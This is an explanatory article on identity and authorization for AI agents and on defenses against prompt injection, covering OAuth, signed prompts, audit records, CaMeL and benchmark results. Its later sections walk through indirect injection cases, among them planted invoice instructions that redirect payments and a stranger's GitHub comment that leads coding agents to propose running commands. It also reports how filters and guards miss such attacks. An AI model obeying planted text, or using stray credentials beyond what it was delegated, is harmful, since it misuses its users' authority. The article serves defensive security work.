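In A2A, each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how callers should log in, with options including API keys, OAuth and certificates. Version 0.3, from July 2025, lets an agent's provider sign the card so that callers can detect a forged one, but signing is optional. The agent that receives a task should authenticate every request, but the caller's identity comes only from a credential sent alongside the message. If that credential is an API key for the scheduling agent, the trip planner can't tell which of the company's employees wants the trip.

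A2A leaves deployers to get these credentials and decide what callers may do. In an IETF draft from January 2026, Kasselman and Lombardo proposed using OAuth and workload identity to fill this gap. In October 2025, South had already described a demand for clearer advice on authentication and authorization in protocols such as MCP.

### The case for new identity systems

Under the workload approach, a company's servers name its agents, issue their credentials and record who delegated what. In a comment below NIST's August post, the security company Hushmesh argues that an agent therefore "effectively inherits the trust boundary of the administrative domain" that runs it. Anyone who relies on the agent also relies on that company's administrators, key storage and policies. If the agent works with agents from five other companies, the result depends on all six companies. Hushmesh wants a new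 foundation that lets outsiders verify these dependencies themselves.

Decentralized identifiers could be part of the foundation for proving whom an AI agent acts for. A person, company or agent can use a private key to prove control of an identifier, without an account with a central provider. Other parties can attach verifiable credentials to the identifier, which are signed statements such as "this person is the finance director of this company".

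The director and the agents could then sign their own grants of authority:

grant 1 = Sign(director's key, scheduler's identifier + read and change calendar + expires Friday)

grant 2 = Sign(scheduler's key, trip planner's identifier + read calendar + expires Tuesday + hash of grant 1)

The trip planner would send both grants to the calendar service and sign its request. The service would verify the signatures and check that the second grant allows no more than the first. An investigator could later verify who made each hand-off without relying on an authorization server's records. The scheduling agent could also make the second grant without contacting a server. DRIP's chain of endorsements works similarly, so a ranger with no phone coverage can check a drone's registration.

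Drawing on its experience building verifiable credentials and digital wallets, SpruceID argues in *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) that agents need identities of their own, and it criticizes reliance on OAuth's delegation procedures. In a blog post about the comments, SpruceID compares prompt injection to a fake fingerprint on a scanner. Scanner designers expect attacks and use several layers of protection. SpruceID similarly wants limits on what agents can do that still hold after an attack has fooled the model.

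astral100, a pseudonymous writer who asked NIST to consider decentralized identifiers, makes a different objection to OAuth. It can stop an agent from reaching a service, but much of what keeps an agent in line is written instructions, such as "never cancel a board meeting". OAuth can't check whether the agent follows these, and astral100 warns against treating them as equivalent to a technical barrier.

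Supporters of existing standards reply that new systems would repeat old work. Kalyanasundaram (2026), of the software company WSO2, agrees that agents should have their own identities but wants to add them to standards that engineers have spent twenty years strengthening. Kasselman and colleagues warn that separately invented systems could fail to work together, and point out that OAuth already has ways to carry authority from one company's server to another's.

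The new systems would not remove the need to trust an organization either. The calendar service can verify that a particular key signed the first grant, but it still needs someone, probably the employer, to confirm that the key belongs to the director. A signed grant is also no better evidence than a token that the agent will follow its written instructions, so astral100's objection applies to both. On the point about trust, Hushmesh would answer that it aims to make such dependencies verifiable, so that the service can see which organization it is relying on and for what.

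The disagreement matters less inside a single company, which already controls the agents, the server and the calendar. Decentralized identifiers make more sense for agents from companies that have no agreement with one another. But these agents would also have to work with calendars, banks and shops that already use OAuth, so reusing existing standards has a large practical advantage.

The two sides also agree on some points. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) argues that traditional identity management fails for agents, and recommends short-lived identities tied to claims that others can verify. Kasselman and colleagues' draft describes similar short-lived credentials, which an agent gets only after checks on its software.

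### NIST's project

NIST has so far favored existing standards. The candidates in its February 2026 concept paper include OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The summary does not list decentralized identifiers. For now, the project also leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, for which decentralized identifiers might be most useful. Booth and colleagues did ask some questions that existing standards don't fully answer, including how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and convey what it intends to do.

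The paper received more than 600 formal responses by NIST's count, Galluzzo (2026) told a conference on November 10 in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. According to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page, NIST has published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.

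NIST's August post, which draws on those comments, reports that companies and identity vendors agree that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates it. The post also recommends replacing bearer tokens with ones that only their rightful holder can use. Agents that run on a person's computer should work inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. Otherwise an agent trying to finish its task might find forgotten credentials and use them to get more access.

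Consumer agents are harder to identify than a company's own agents. A shop has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself, and if the customer has given the agent a password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passkeys, is working on agent credentials linked to users' identities, but NIST describes this work as early-stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

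On September 15, NIST finalized its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, which were still a draft when the August post appeared. In that post, NIST had promised a follow-up on the principles behind lasting agent designs, which it published on October 27 as Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Neither post is a binding standard. NIST plans more blog posts and publications, and is still considering a project to demonstrate how the standards apply to agents.

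### The IETF's November meeting

The WIMSE working group had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft by September 9, 2026. Adoption means that the group will develop the document, not that the IETF has approved it as a standard.

WIMSE and the OAuth working group held a joint session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan reports that they discussed whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Suppose a company runs 300 copies of its scheduling agent and an attacker takes over one of them. If all 300 share an identifier, a calendar service can't use it to block only the compromised copy. If each has its own, the service may have to deal with thousands of unfamiliar identifiers, many of which last only a few minutes. The same question arises when an agent creates sub-agents.

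Another session, called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, looked at how to trace what agents do for people and for one another. It was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to explore a topic before deciding whether to form a working group. Flanagan says the meetings raised questions about identity, delegation and privacy but did not settle them. She expects that deciding when to use the new mechanisms and what information to send through them will be at least as hard as building them.

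### What the director asked for

Suppose the director tells the scheduling agent to find an hour for the supplier this week. The week is full, so the agent deletes a board meeting to make room. The token is genuine and current, and it allows the agent to change the director's calendar, so the calendar service has no reason to refuse. It would have received the same token if the director had asked for the deletion, or if a line hidden in the supplier's email had led the agent to make it.

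The problem starts when someone converts the director's request into permissions. Kasselman and colleagues call the request a mission and note that people usually express it in ordinary language. "Find an hour this week" has to become a permission such as "calendar.write", which loses most of what the director meant. Under the draft, this conversion should happen before the agent asks for access, but the method is out of scope.

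More detailed permissions would help. NIST's August post mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that could let the director approve one new event on Thursday afternoon instead of any change to the calendar, so the agent couldn't delete the board meeting. But the agent would have to know which permissions to request, and it often finds out what it needs only as it works. One reader of NIST's post argues that an agent can change tools or hand work to another agent partway through a task, so every permission can be valid while nobody knows whether the work still matches what the person authorized.

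The authorization server could also ask the director to approve each important action, for example through a notification on the director's phone. Under the draft, clicking "allow" in the agent's own window is not enough, and the agent has to turn the click into an approval from the authorization server. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the OAuth-based method they suggest for this was not designed for questions that come up mid-task. Frequent questions also make people careless, which NIST compares to attacks in which a thief keeps sending login requests to someone's phone until the person approves one.

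Transaction tokens can protect the amount the agent asked for, but they can't show that the director wanted to pay it either, because the payment service creates them after the agent's request arrives.

The draft requires companies to keep tamper-evident logs. Each entry must include at least the agent, the user, the service, the requested action, the decision and the time, along with any risk information that affected the decision. It does not have to include the user's instruction. A complete log could therefore show that the scheduling agent deleted the board meeting at 14:12 with the director's authority, but not whether the director had told it to. To establish that, the company would need a reliable record of the instruction.

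## Signing the instruction itself

A company could keep a more reliable record of what the director asked for if it protected the instruction as well as the access token. Three proposals protect instructions in different ways. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) attaches a signature and a set of limits to each prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) keeps a signed record of a person's request and of each later hand-off between agents. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) adds check values to the text a model reads.

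| | Authenticated prompts | HDP | A2AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check covers | A prompt, its limits and its link to the previous prompt | The person's request and each hand-off | Each input, such as a user's message or an email |
| Who creates it | The agent | An issuer acting for the person | Software around the model |
| Who verifies it | Software in front of each tool | An auditor, afterwards | Software around the model, before the model reads the input |
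| What ordinary code decides | Whether the signature is valid and the action is within the limits | Whether anyone has altered the record | Whether the input has changed and the agent may use a tool |
| What depends on someone or something reading the text | An optional score for how far a request has drifted | Whether the agents did what the person asked | Whether the model obeys the security rules in its context |

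None of the three requires the user to sign anything.

### Limits that can only get tighter

When the director types a request, the agent turns it into a root prompt with its own ID and limits, then signs it:

signature = Sign(agent's private key, hash of text + ID + parent's ID + limits + other details)

If the agent later writes a new prompt for part of the task, it includes in that prompt the text, ID and signature of both the root prompt and the prompt just before the new one. Because each prompt includes only these two earlier prompts, its size stays about the same however long the chain gets.

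The limits consist of allowed resources, forbidden resources and constraints such as a maximum amount. A new prompt may use only what the previous prompt, the tool and the company all allow. Anything that one of them forbids stays forbidden, and the lowest maximum applies. An agent therefore can't gain permissions by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Rajagopalan and Rao prove this mathematically, but their proof covers only the limits, not the meaning of the text.

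An enforcement point, which is ordinary software in front of each tool, looks up the agent's public key, verifies the signature and combines the limits. The language model has no part in this decision. An optional extra check uses a model to compare the root prompt with the current request and score how far they have drifted apart. Rajagopalan and Rao treat this score as advisory.

Because the agent signs the root prompt too, a compromised agent could probably sign one that the director never wrote. The limits set by the tool and the company would still apply, but the director's would not.

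The system also protects the agent's history of earlier steps by including each result in a chain of hashes:

new hash = SHA-256(previous hash + signature on the request + result)

If someone changes an old result, the later hashes no longer match. But if a tool fetches an invoice that already contains a planted instruction, the invoice enters the history as a genuine result.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false positives and 1.8% overhead. The categories include planted instructions, replayed prompts and series of harmless-looking steps that lead to a forbidden one. They give a sample attack for each category but leave the full evaluation details to appendices they promise to provide once the paper is accepted. They don't state the number of attempts, the models or the number of harmless requests, so it is hard to tell how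 much the result means. Their companion paper, *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), reports the same perfect score on 174 test cases. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform they used.

A perfect score for enforcing a policy is also little evidence that the policy is good. In one of the sample attacks, a rule against names containing "credential" blocks a request to read a file called "cred.txt", though an ordinary wildcard search would miss that file because its name doesn't contain the whole word. Rajagopalan and Rao describe writing policies as the biggest limitation of their approach.

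### A $500 permission and a planted request

Suppose the director wants an agent to pay invoices from three suppliers, Harbor Print, Northfield Paper and Lake Street Catering. In *Authenticated Workflows*, users get a temporary key pair when they log in, which could let the director sign the permission directly. The orchestrating agent then passes a lower limit to a sub-agent, using a signed grant like those in the previous section:

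permission 1 = Sign(director's key, pay the three listed suppliers + up to $500 per payment + before 17:00)

permission 2 = Sign(orchestrating agent's key, sub-agent's ID + up to $200 per payment + permission 1)

The payment tool verifies both signatures and the sub-agent's signature on its request. It then works out the limit:

limit = smaller of $500 and $200 = $200

The sub-agent opens a $150 invoice from Harbor Print. The table shows what would happen if the sub-agent followed the invoice correctly, paid it late, or obeyed instructions an attacker had hidden in it.

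| Sub-agent's request | Reason for the request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $150 to Harbor Print at 16:10 | Genuine invoice | Paid |
| $150 to Harbor Print at 17:05 | Genuine invoice, paid late | Refused, because the permission has expired |
| $900 to Harbor Print at 16:10 | Planted instruction | Refused, because it is over $200 |
| $150 to an unlisted company at 16:10 | Planted instruction | Refused, because the company is not on the list |
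| $150 to Northfield Paper at 16:10 | Planted instruction | Paid |

The last payment goes to the wrong supplier even though every check works as designed. The payment tool has a record that the director allowed payments to Northfield Paper, but no record that the invoice came from Harbor Print. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method does not verify intent or prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has.

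The orchestrating agent could have prevented this by limiting the sub-agent to Harbor Print, but only if it had the supplier's name before the sub-agent opened the invoice. Another solution is an attestation, a signed statement that an earlier step has finished. The payment tool could require the purchasing system to attest that it had matched this supplier and amount to an order. The purchasing system would have to use its own records for the match, since the sub-agent's account of the invoice might be wrong.

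The limit also applies to each payment separately, so twenty planted requests for $150 would add up to $3,000 without any exceeding $200. If the director meant $500 overall, the payment tool would have to keep a running total.

### HDP's record for auditors

HDP would not stop any of these payments, and Dalugoda no longer intends it to. In the original version, agents and tools verified an HDP token before acting. The revision of October 6, 2026, removes those checks and forbids services from using a token to grant or refuse a request. A reviewer, Alan Karp, had pointed out that the checks would create a second access control system alongside the main one. The second system would give attackers another target, and the main system might treat its refusals as failures it wasn't designed to handle. When the revision came out, the published software still followed the earlier version.

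A token contains the person's request, ideally in their own words, and the permissions they declared. The issuer, which can be a person or a system acting for them, signs this information and then signs an entry for each hand-off:

root signature = Sign(issuer's key, token details + person + request and permissions)

signature on entry 2 = Sign(issuer's key, root signature + signed entry 1 + entry 2)

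Each entry includes a summary of how the agent understood its task. For the planted payment to Northfield Paper, the record might look like this.

| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Director's request | Pay listed suppliers up to $500 before 17:00 |
| Entry 1, orchestrating agent | Give the invoices to the payment sub-agent with a $200 limit |
| Entry 2, sub-agent | Pay Northfield Paper $150 |

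An auditor can verify the signatures with ordinary software and the issuer's public key, even offline. The auditor then has to read the entries and judge whether the agents did what the director wanted. This could reveal the kind of mistake Dalugoda compares to an intern who goes out for a coffee and comes back with a pound of beans. The payment to Northfield Paper is harder to spot because it fits the request, so the auditor would also need to see the invoice.

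The record is only as accurate as the summaries. If the sub-agent had written "Pay Harbor Print $150", the issuer would have signed that instead. In the original paper, Dalugoda acknowledges that HDP alone cannot detect a misleading summary. The October revision recommends having software outside the agent's control, such as a gateway in front of its tools, write the entries where possible.

The $200 limit in the first entry is only a description. HDP does not let an agent narrow the declared permissions when it passes on a task, so formally recording the lower limit would require a new token from the issuer. Even then, the payment system would have to enforce the limit separately.

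The issuer signs every entry with the same key, so the signature on an entry does not prove that the agent it names agreed to the hand-off or even knew about it. Agents must also contact the issuer each time they add an entry. Dalugoda plans to let agents sign with their own keys as an option in a future version.

Entries may also be missing. If an orchestrating agent deletes the most recent entries to hide what its sub-agents did, the shorter record still passes verification. An agent can pass on a task without adding an entry. For important records, Dalugoda recommends keeping an authenticated receipt that includes a hash of the whole token. This receipt would work somewhat like the signed receipts NASA proposed for flight plans. It would reveal a later deletion, but not a hand-off that nobody recorded.

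An agent that works for two directors could also record a payment under the wrong director's token. If both had authorized payments to that supplier, nothing in the record would reveal the mistake.

Dalugoda has not reported any tests of HDP against attacks. The original paper gives only performance figures: a token with ten hand-offs takes less than 2 milliseconds to verify and is about 4 to 8 kilobytes long.

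### A2AS's hashes in the model's context

A2AS, which is separate from the A2A protocol, works on the text just before a model reads it. Software around the model wraps each user message or tool result in tags that show where it came from. It also adds an integrity hash, a short value computed from details such as the input's origin and content. In one example, a user's request for a weekly email report has the hash 7c3d0c6d. Before the model sees the request, the software can check whether the hash matches it and reject the request if it doesn't.

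Neelou and colleagues compare this to signing API requests with HMAC, but they do not specify the algorithm or who would hold the secret key. Without a secret key, an attacker could change a message and compute a new hash for it, just as they could recompute the checksum in a MAVLink message. The hash in the example is also only 32 bits long, compared with 48 bits for MAVLink's signature.

A matching hash shows that the input has not changed since the software computed it, but the input may have been harmful from the start. In one of A2AS's examples, an invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. The software would compute a valid hash for the whole invoice, including the hidden instruction.

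A2AS relies on other protections to stop this attack. A behavior certificate lists what an agent may do, and ordinary code enforces it, so the company could prevent an agent that reads invoices from scheduling payments. The remaining protections are written rules that the model has to follow, such as treating everything inside a tool's tags as untrusted or asking a person to confirm a new bank account. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret these rules differently and that small models may not reason well enough to apply them.

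Neelou and colleagues say that the written rules significantly reduce successful attacks, but they report no tests of A2AS and list benchmarking as future work. The sample conversations in which a model spots a planted instruction are illustrations.

### When an agent rewrites the request

When a ground station signs a MAVLink command, the drone verifies the same bytes it acts on. Similarly, a supplier that receives a signed flight plan from another supplier can plan around exactly what the other signed. An AI agent, however, often has to put a request into its own words.

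Suppose the director writes, "Pay this week's invoices, but hold any from suppliers we're in a dispute with." The orchestrating agent tells the sub-agent, "Pay Harbor Print's invoice for $150," and doesn't mention the dispute. Even if the director signed the original request, only the orchestrating agent's signature covers the sentence that leads to the payment. Authenticated prompts link the two sentences, and HDP can record both, but neither proves that they mean the same thing.

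Drone systems occasionally have a similar problem, as when a ground station writes a position report from the drone's data and signs it. But a program can copy a position by a fixed rule, whereas an agent has to interpret the director's sentence. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) separates what the user wrote, what the software took it to mean, and how much of that the policy allows. The software loses the director's condition about disputes when it interprets the sentence, before any policy applies.

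*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested what signing can and can't do about this, using 48 artificial tasks about IT access, finance approvals and vendor onboarding. The request in each task mixed two mandatory requirements with preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule. An orchestrating agent read the request and wrote instructions for two workers and for another agent that made the final decision.

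In the signed version, the orchestrating agent copied each requirement word for word from the request and translated it into a rule that software could check, such as a maximum for the sum of two settings. The software discarded any quotation that did not appear in the request, signed the list, and later compared the final decision with the rules. If the decision broke a rule, the agent got one more try. If the second decision also broke a rule, the software refused to carry it out.

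The table shows how often the system still carried out a decision that broke one of the user's requirements. The second and third models each did 36 of the tasks.

| Model | No attack | List changed after signing | Line added to the request before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 0% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 0% | 97.2% |

The zeros are expected, because changing a signed list invalidates the signature. The system refused to act in these cases, so it did not complete the user's task either. When Chen and colleagues left out the signature, the system using Qwen3-8B broke a requirement in 79.2% of the runs with a changed list, because the software enforced the attacker's rules.

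Signing did not help when the attacker added a line to the request before the orchestrating agent read it. The line might say that a requirement no longer applied. The agent often left that requirement out of the list or changed it, and the software signed the result. Every broken requirement in this test came from a list that was wrong before the software signed it.

Agents also made mistakes without an attacker. Of 139 items that passed the initial checks in the Qwen3-8B runs, 54 were preferences that the agent had labeled as mandatory. The quotations were genuine, so checking them against the request did not catch these errors. When Chen and colleagues gave the system correct lists, it never carried out a decision that broke a requirement. For gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, an ordinary structured list with no signature or checks did slightly better than the signed one when there was no attack.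 With the ordinary list, 2.8% of gpt-oss-20b runs and 8.3% of gemma-4-12b runs broke a requirement.

These models were small, and stronger ones might make fewer mistakes. But the attacks were also simple. Chen and colleagues used three fixed templates for the added line and did not try to disguise it.

Chen and colleagues also designed checks to run before signing, including one for requirements missing from the list. When they applied the checks to the recorded runs, the checks blocked every harmful decision that the added lines had caused. But the checks also refused 45.8% of ordinary requests for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b, although some of those requests would have led to a broken requirement anyway. Some of the words the checks looked for came from the attack templates, so an attacker who used different wording might get through.

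*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a related problem in AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents. As Chen and colleagues summarize it, text in product descriptions led agents to fill shopping carts with items the user did not intend to buy, but the signatures on the purchases were still valid.

A user can avoid the problem by approving the exact action in advance. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who has reviewed a code change and asks an agent only to apply it. The programmer can approve a hash of the change, and the software can refuse anything else. If the programmer instead asks the agent to find and fix a bug, there is nothing to hash yet, so the system has to judge whether the agent's fix matches the request.

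The director could likewise sign an instruction to pay Harbor Print exactly $150 for a particular invoice. The payment tool would then refuse the planted request to pay Northfield Paper. But the director would have to open and check the invoice first, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to do.

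## Prompt injection through an authenticated agent

A user who leaves the details of a task to an agent also has to let it read text from other people, such as emails, web pages and comments. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in that text. The agent already has valid credentials and can use them to do what the attacker wants, so the attacker does not need to steal a password or forge a signature.

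Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) with permission to write to a system folder. A user without that permission told it to save output under the name of a billing file in the folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler was genuine and its permission was valid, but the user who chose the file had no right to change it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a form of the same problem, in which untrusted text directs an agent that acts with its user's authority.

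### A stranger's comment

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) demonstrates such an attack on three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A developer asks the agent to deal with a problem reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can comment on the report, but a comment from a project maintainer carries more weight. The agents mistook an outsider's comment for a maintainer's and proposed running a command from it on the developer's computer.

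The agents asked for approval first, but they presented the command as a maintainer's fix, so a developer would probably have agreed. In a second demonstration, text in an outsider's proposed code change led the agents to treat the code as already reviewed by them, and they moved to accept it without checking it. All three companies acknowledged the problems. These were researchers' tests, and no real users lost anything.

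Authentication worked throughout. GitHub had recorded which account posted the comment and sent the agent the correct name. The agent was genuine and had the developer's permission to read the report. The error came afterwards, when the model read GitHub's reply and attributed the comment to the wrong person. Signing the developer's prompt would not have helped, because the developer had asked the agent to deal with the problem.

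### Why a drone does not obey a position report

A flight controller, the computer that steers a drone, keeps commands and data apart by reading each message according to its type. In MAVLink, message number 33 is a position report and number 76 is a command, and the software runs different code for each. The code for position reports reads four particular bytes as the longitude, stored as a whole number of ten-millionths of a degree. If an attacker put the letters "LAND" in those bytes, the software would read them as 114.6 degrees east, not as a command to land.

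A report with typed fields can still be false. As an earlier section explained, a drone may swerve to avoid an aircraft that an attacker has invented. But a false traffic report can affect the drone only in ways its programmers provided for, so it can't unlock the motors or replace the mission.

A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and the results from its tools as one stream of text. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has learned to interpret them only from examples. Choi and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, which applies fixed rules about where a field starts and ends. The model has to judge where each part starts and ends, and a carefully written email or comment can mislead it. The comparison with a flight controller is inferred from how the two systems work.

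### Training models to rank instructions

One response is to train the model to give some sources priority over others. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI called this an instruction hierarchy in 2024. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's, then text from tools. Training uses examples in which lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text, and rewards the model for ignoring the lower-ranked text.

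A model's own training works well against familiar attacks. AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives an agent routine tasks in simulated accounts, such as email and banking, and plants attacks in the material it reads. Choi and colleagues ran 935 of these attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with no protection beyond its training, and only 0.2% succeeded.

Real attackers, however, aren't limited to a fixed set of attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites results from the Gray Swan arena, a competition in attacking AI agents, where 272,000 attempts produced success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% against 13 frontier models. It also cites the TRAP benchmark, where success rates ranged from 13% to 43% across six frontier models.

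Even the lowest of these rates is high for a security check. An attacker who sent 200 messages, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, would have about a 63% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

By comparison, someone guessing a MAVLink check value has almost no chance of success.

All of these results predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the model's system card, Anthropic's report on safety tests, has a section on prompt injection in agents. A newer model may well do better than the 13 in the arena, but even one with a tenth of the best model's attack success rate would let through one attack in 2,000.

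Training a model to rank instructions also does little against false information. In the GitHub case, the agent was still doing what the developer had asked but was wrong about who had written the comment. Choi and colleagues added 108 attacks of this kind to AgentDojo, and 49.1% succeeded against GPT-5.2.

Adding a second model as a guard made little difference. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter that looks for planted instructions, detected none of the 108. Another guard, which compares the agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 and referred the other 14 to a person. It gave the right reason for only one of those referrals, so the person would probably have looked for the wrong problem.

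Filters can also interfere with ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks to suit each defense, tested a filter called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped all the fixed attacks but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. The generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed ones had with no filter.

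### Tracking where data came from

The other response is to assume that an attack may fool the model and use ordinary code to limit the consequences. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025.

Suppose a manager tells an agent, "Send the sales report to the person named in Tuesday's meeting notes," and guests at the meeting can edit the notes. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first reads only the manager's request and writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the address, opens the report and sends it. Ordinary software then runs the program. When the program needs an address, the second model finds one in the notes. The second model cannot use tools, so a line in the notes telling it to delete files has no effect.

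Separating the models does not protect the address itself. A guest could replace it with another one, and the program would send the report there without a single step having changed. CaMeL therefore attaches labels to every value, which record where it came from and who may read it. Before the software sends the email, it applies a rule such as:

send only if the recipient is one of the report's permitted readers

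If only employees may read the report, the software refuses to send it to an outside address. Ordinary permissions are less precise. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email at all, an attacker can make it send confidential data in a plausible message.

The labels have to follow the data as the agent combines it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use two, "untrusted" and "secret", and give each result all the labels of the material that went into it:

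labels(result) = labels(first input) ∪ labels(second input)

A summary that combines a secret report with a stranger's email is therefore both secret and untrusted. The software can refuse to publish the summary because it is secret, and refuse to take a payment amount from it because it is untrusted.

Researchers call this method information-flow control. It resembles a flight controller's typed fields because code outside the model determines how each piece of data can be used.

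### The cost in completed tasks

Choi and colleagues compared several defenses against their 108 false-data attacks, all with GPT-5.2. They also measured how many of 96 ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training alone | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes added to field names, which an attacker can't predict | 28.7% | 83.3% |
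| Progent, software that checks each tool call against a policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strictest setting | 0% | 36.5% |

At one setting, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. At its normal setting, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded because a bug removed the labels from values that the second model had extracted. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

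*SecureClaw* (2026) found a similar tradeoff between security and task completion. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing design, completed 59 but did not stop every attack. CaMeL ran through an adapter in this comparison, which may have affected its score.

The agent is less useful partly because the first model has to plan before reading any data. If a manager asks the agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox, the first model can't write a useful program without knowing what the emails contain. If the software labels everything from a web page as untrusted, it may also block actions that depend on a harmless page.

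Garby and colleagues recovered much of this loss by letting the first model mark certain data as trusted in its program before either model reads any outside data. They tested their agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, pairing 16 tasks with 9 attacks and running each pair three times on each of three models, for 1,296 runs. Two attacks succeeded. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score.

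Their analysis also shows that planning alone, without labels, was enough to stop the attack in 97 of the 144 pairs. In those pairs, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, such as a payment tool when the user had asked only for a summary, so a program written in advance would not include that step. Labels mattered in the other 47. With CaMeL's checks off, 138 of 141 runs of this kind on one of the models ended in a successful attack.

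The tracking software can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a marker to "rich" and clears it only if a customer's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, CaMeL never runs the line that clears the marker, so it never labels the marker secret. The program can then email an outsider if the marker is still "rich", which reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues wrote their own system in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that it has no gaps of this type. The guarantee still depends on developers labeling data sources correctly, and it doesn't cover data the program has marked as trusted.

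### Attacks that look like the task

In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, the user told the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent was following the user's request when it paid the attacker. Software that refused to take payment details from any file would have stopped the attacks, but it would also have stopped the user from paying a genuine bill this way. The CaMeL paper reports the same case in its tests and treats it as outside what the system can prevent.

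A benchmark can count an attack as successful when the agent has not really failed. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that the TACIT system stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark except one. In that case, the user had asked for a booking at one hotel, and the attacker had added praise for a second hotel to the first one's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo counted the mention of the second hotel as a successful attack.

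Limits on the type of action do not help when the attacker wants the same type of action as the user. *Bounded Agents* lists 14 such cases, including attacks that change a scheduled payment when the user has asked the agent to change one. The permission is correct and the agent needs it, so the software would have to check the details of the action.

Those details are easier to check if the user supplies them. *AutoDojo* sorted AgentDojo's banking tasks by how much the user left the agent to decide. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with no added defense succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user specified everything. The pattern largely held for the other types of task and for several defenses, though the model is an older one.

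### Does intent matter more than identity?

Some writers conclude that the industry is working on the wrong problem. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer for agents will show a site which agent is visiting, but not whether to let it in. The GitHub case supports this view, since every identity in it was correct. So do the 14 cases in *Bounded Agents*, in which the same agent would use the same permission whether it was acting for the user or the attacker.

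The reply is that nobody can check an intention without knowing whose it is. Suppose an agent asks a hospital's records system for a patient's test results and gives the purpose as treatment. The request is reasonable if the agent works for the patient's doctor, but alarming if it works for the patient's neighbor, a clerk at the hospital. The stated purpose is the same in both cases, and an attacker could give it just as easily. NIST's August post, subtitled *Why Agentic AI Needs a Strong Identity Foundation*, takes this side.

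The defenses that work best against injection also depend on identity. CaMeL can check whether a recipient may read a report only if it has a reliable list of permitted readers and can identify the recipient. A coding agent that gives more weight to maintainers' comments needs an authenticated record of who wrote each comment, kept separate from text the commenter controls.

Surapani and colleagues combine the two positions by keeping two records. One tracks who passed authority to whom, from the user down to the tool, and the other tracks where each piece of content came from. An email account appears in both because the agent needs permission to open it and strangers can write to it. Before every action, software in front of each tool would check both records to see whether the user granted enough authority and whether the content that prompted the action came from a source allowed to prompt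 it.

This framing of the dispute is more useful because it replaces a question about the agent's intent, which no one can observe directly, with a question about records. It still would not catch the payment file, since the user had told the agent to follow the file. Surapani and colleagues also reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that could reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

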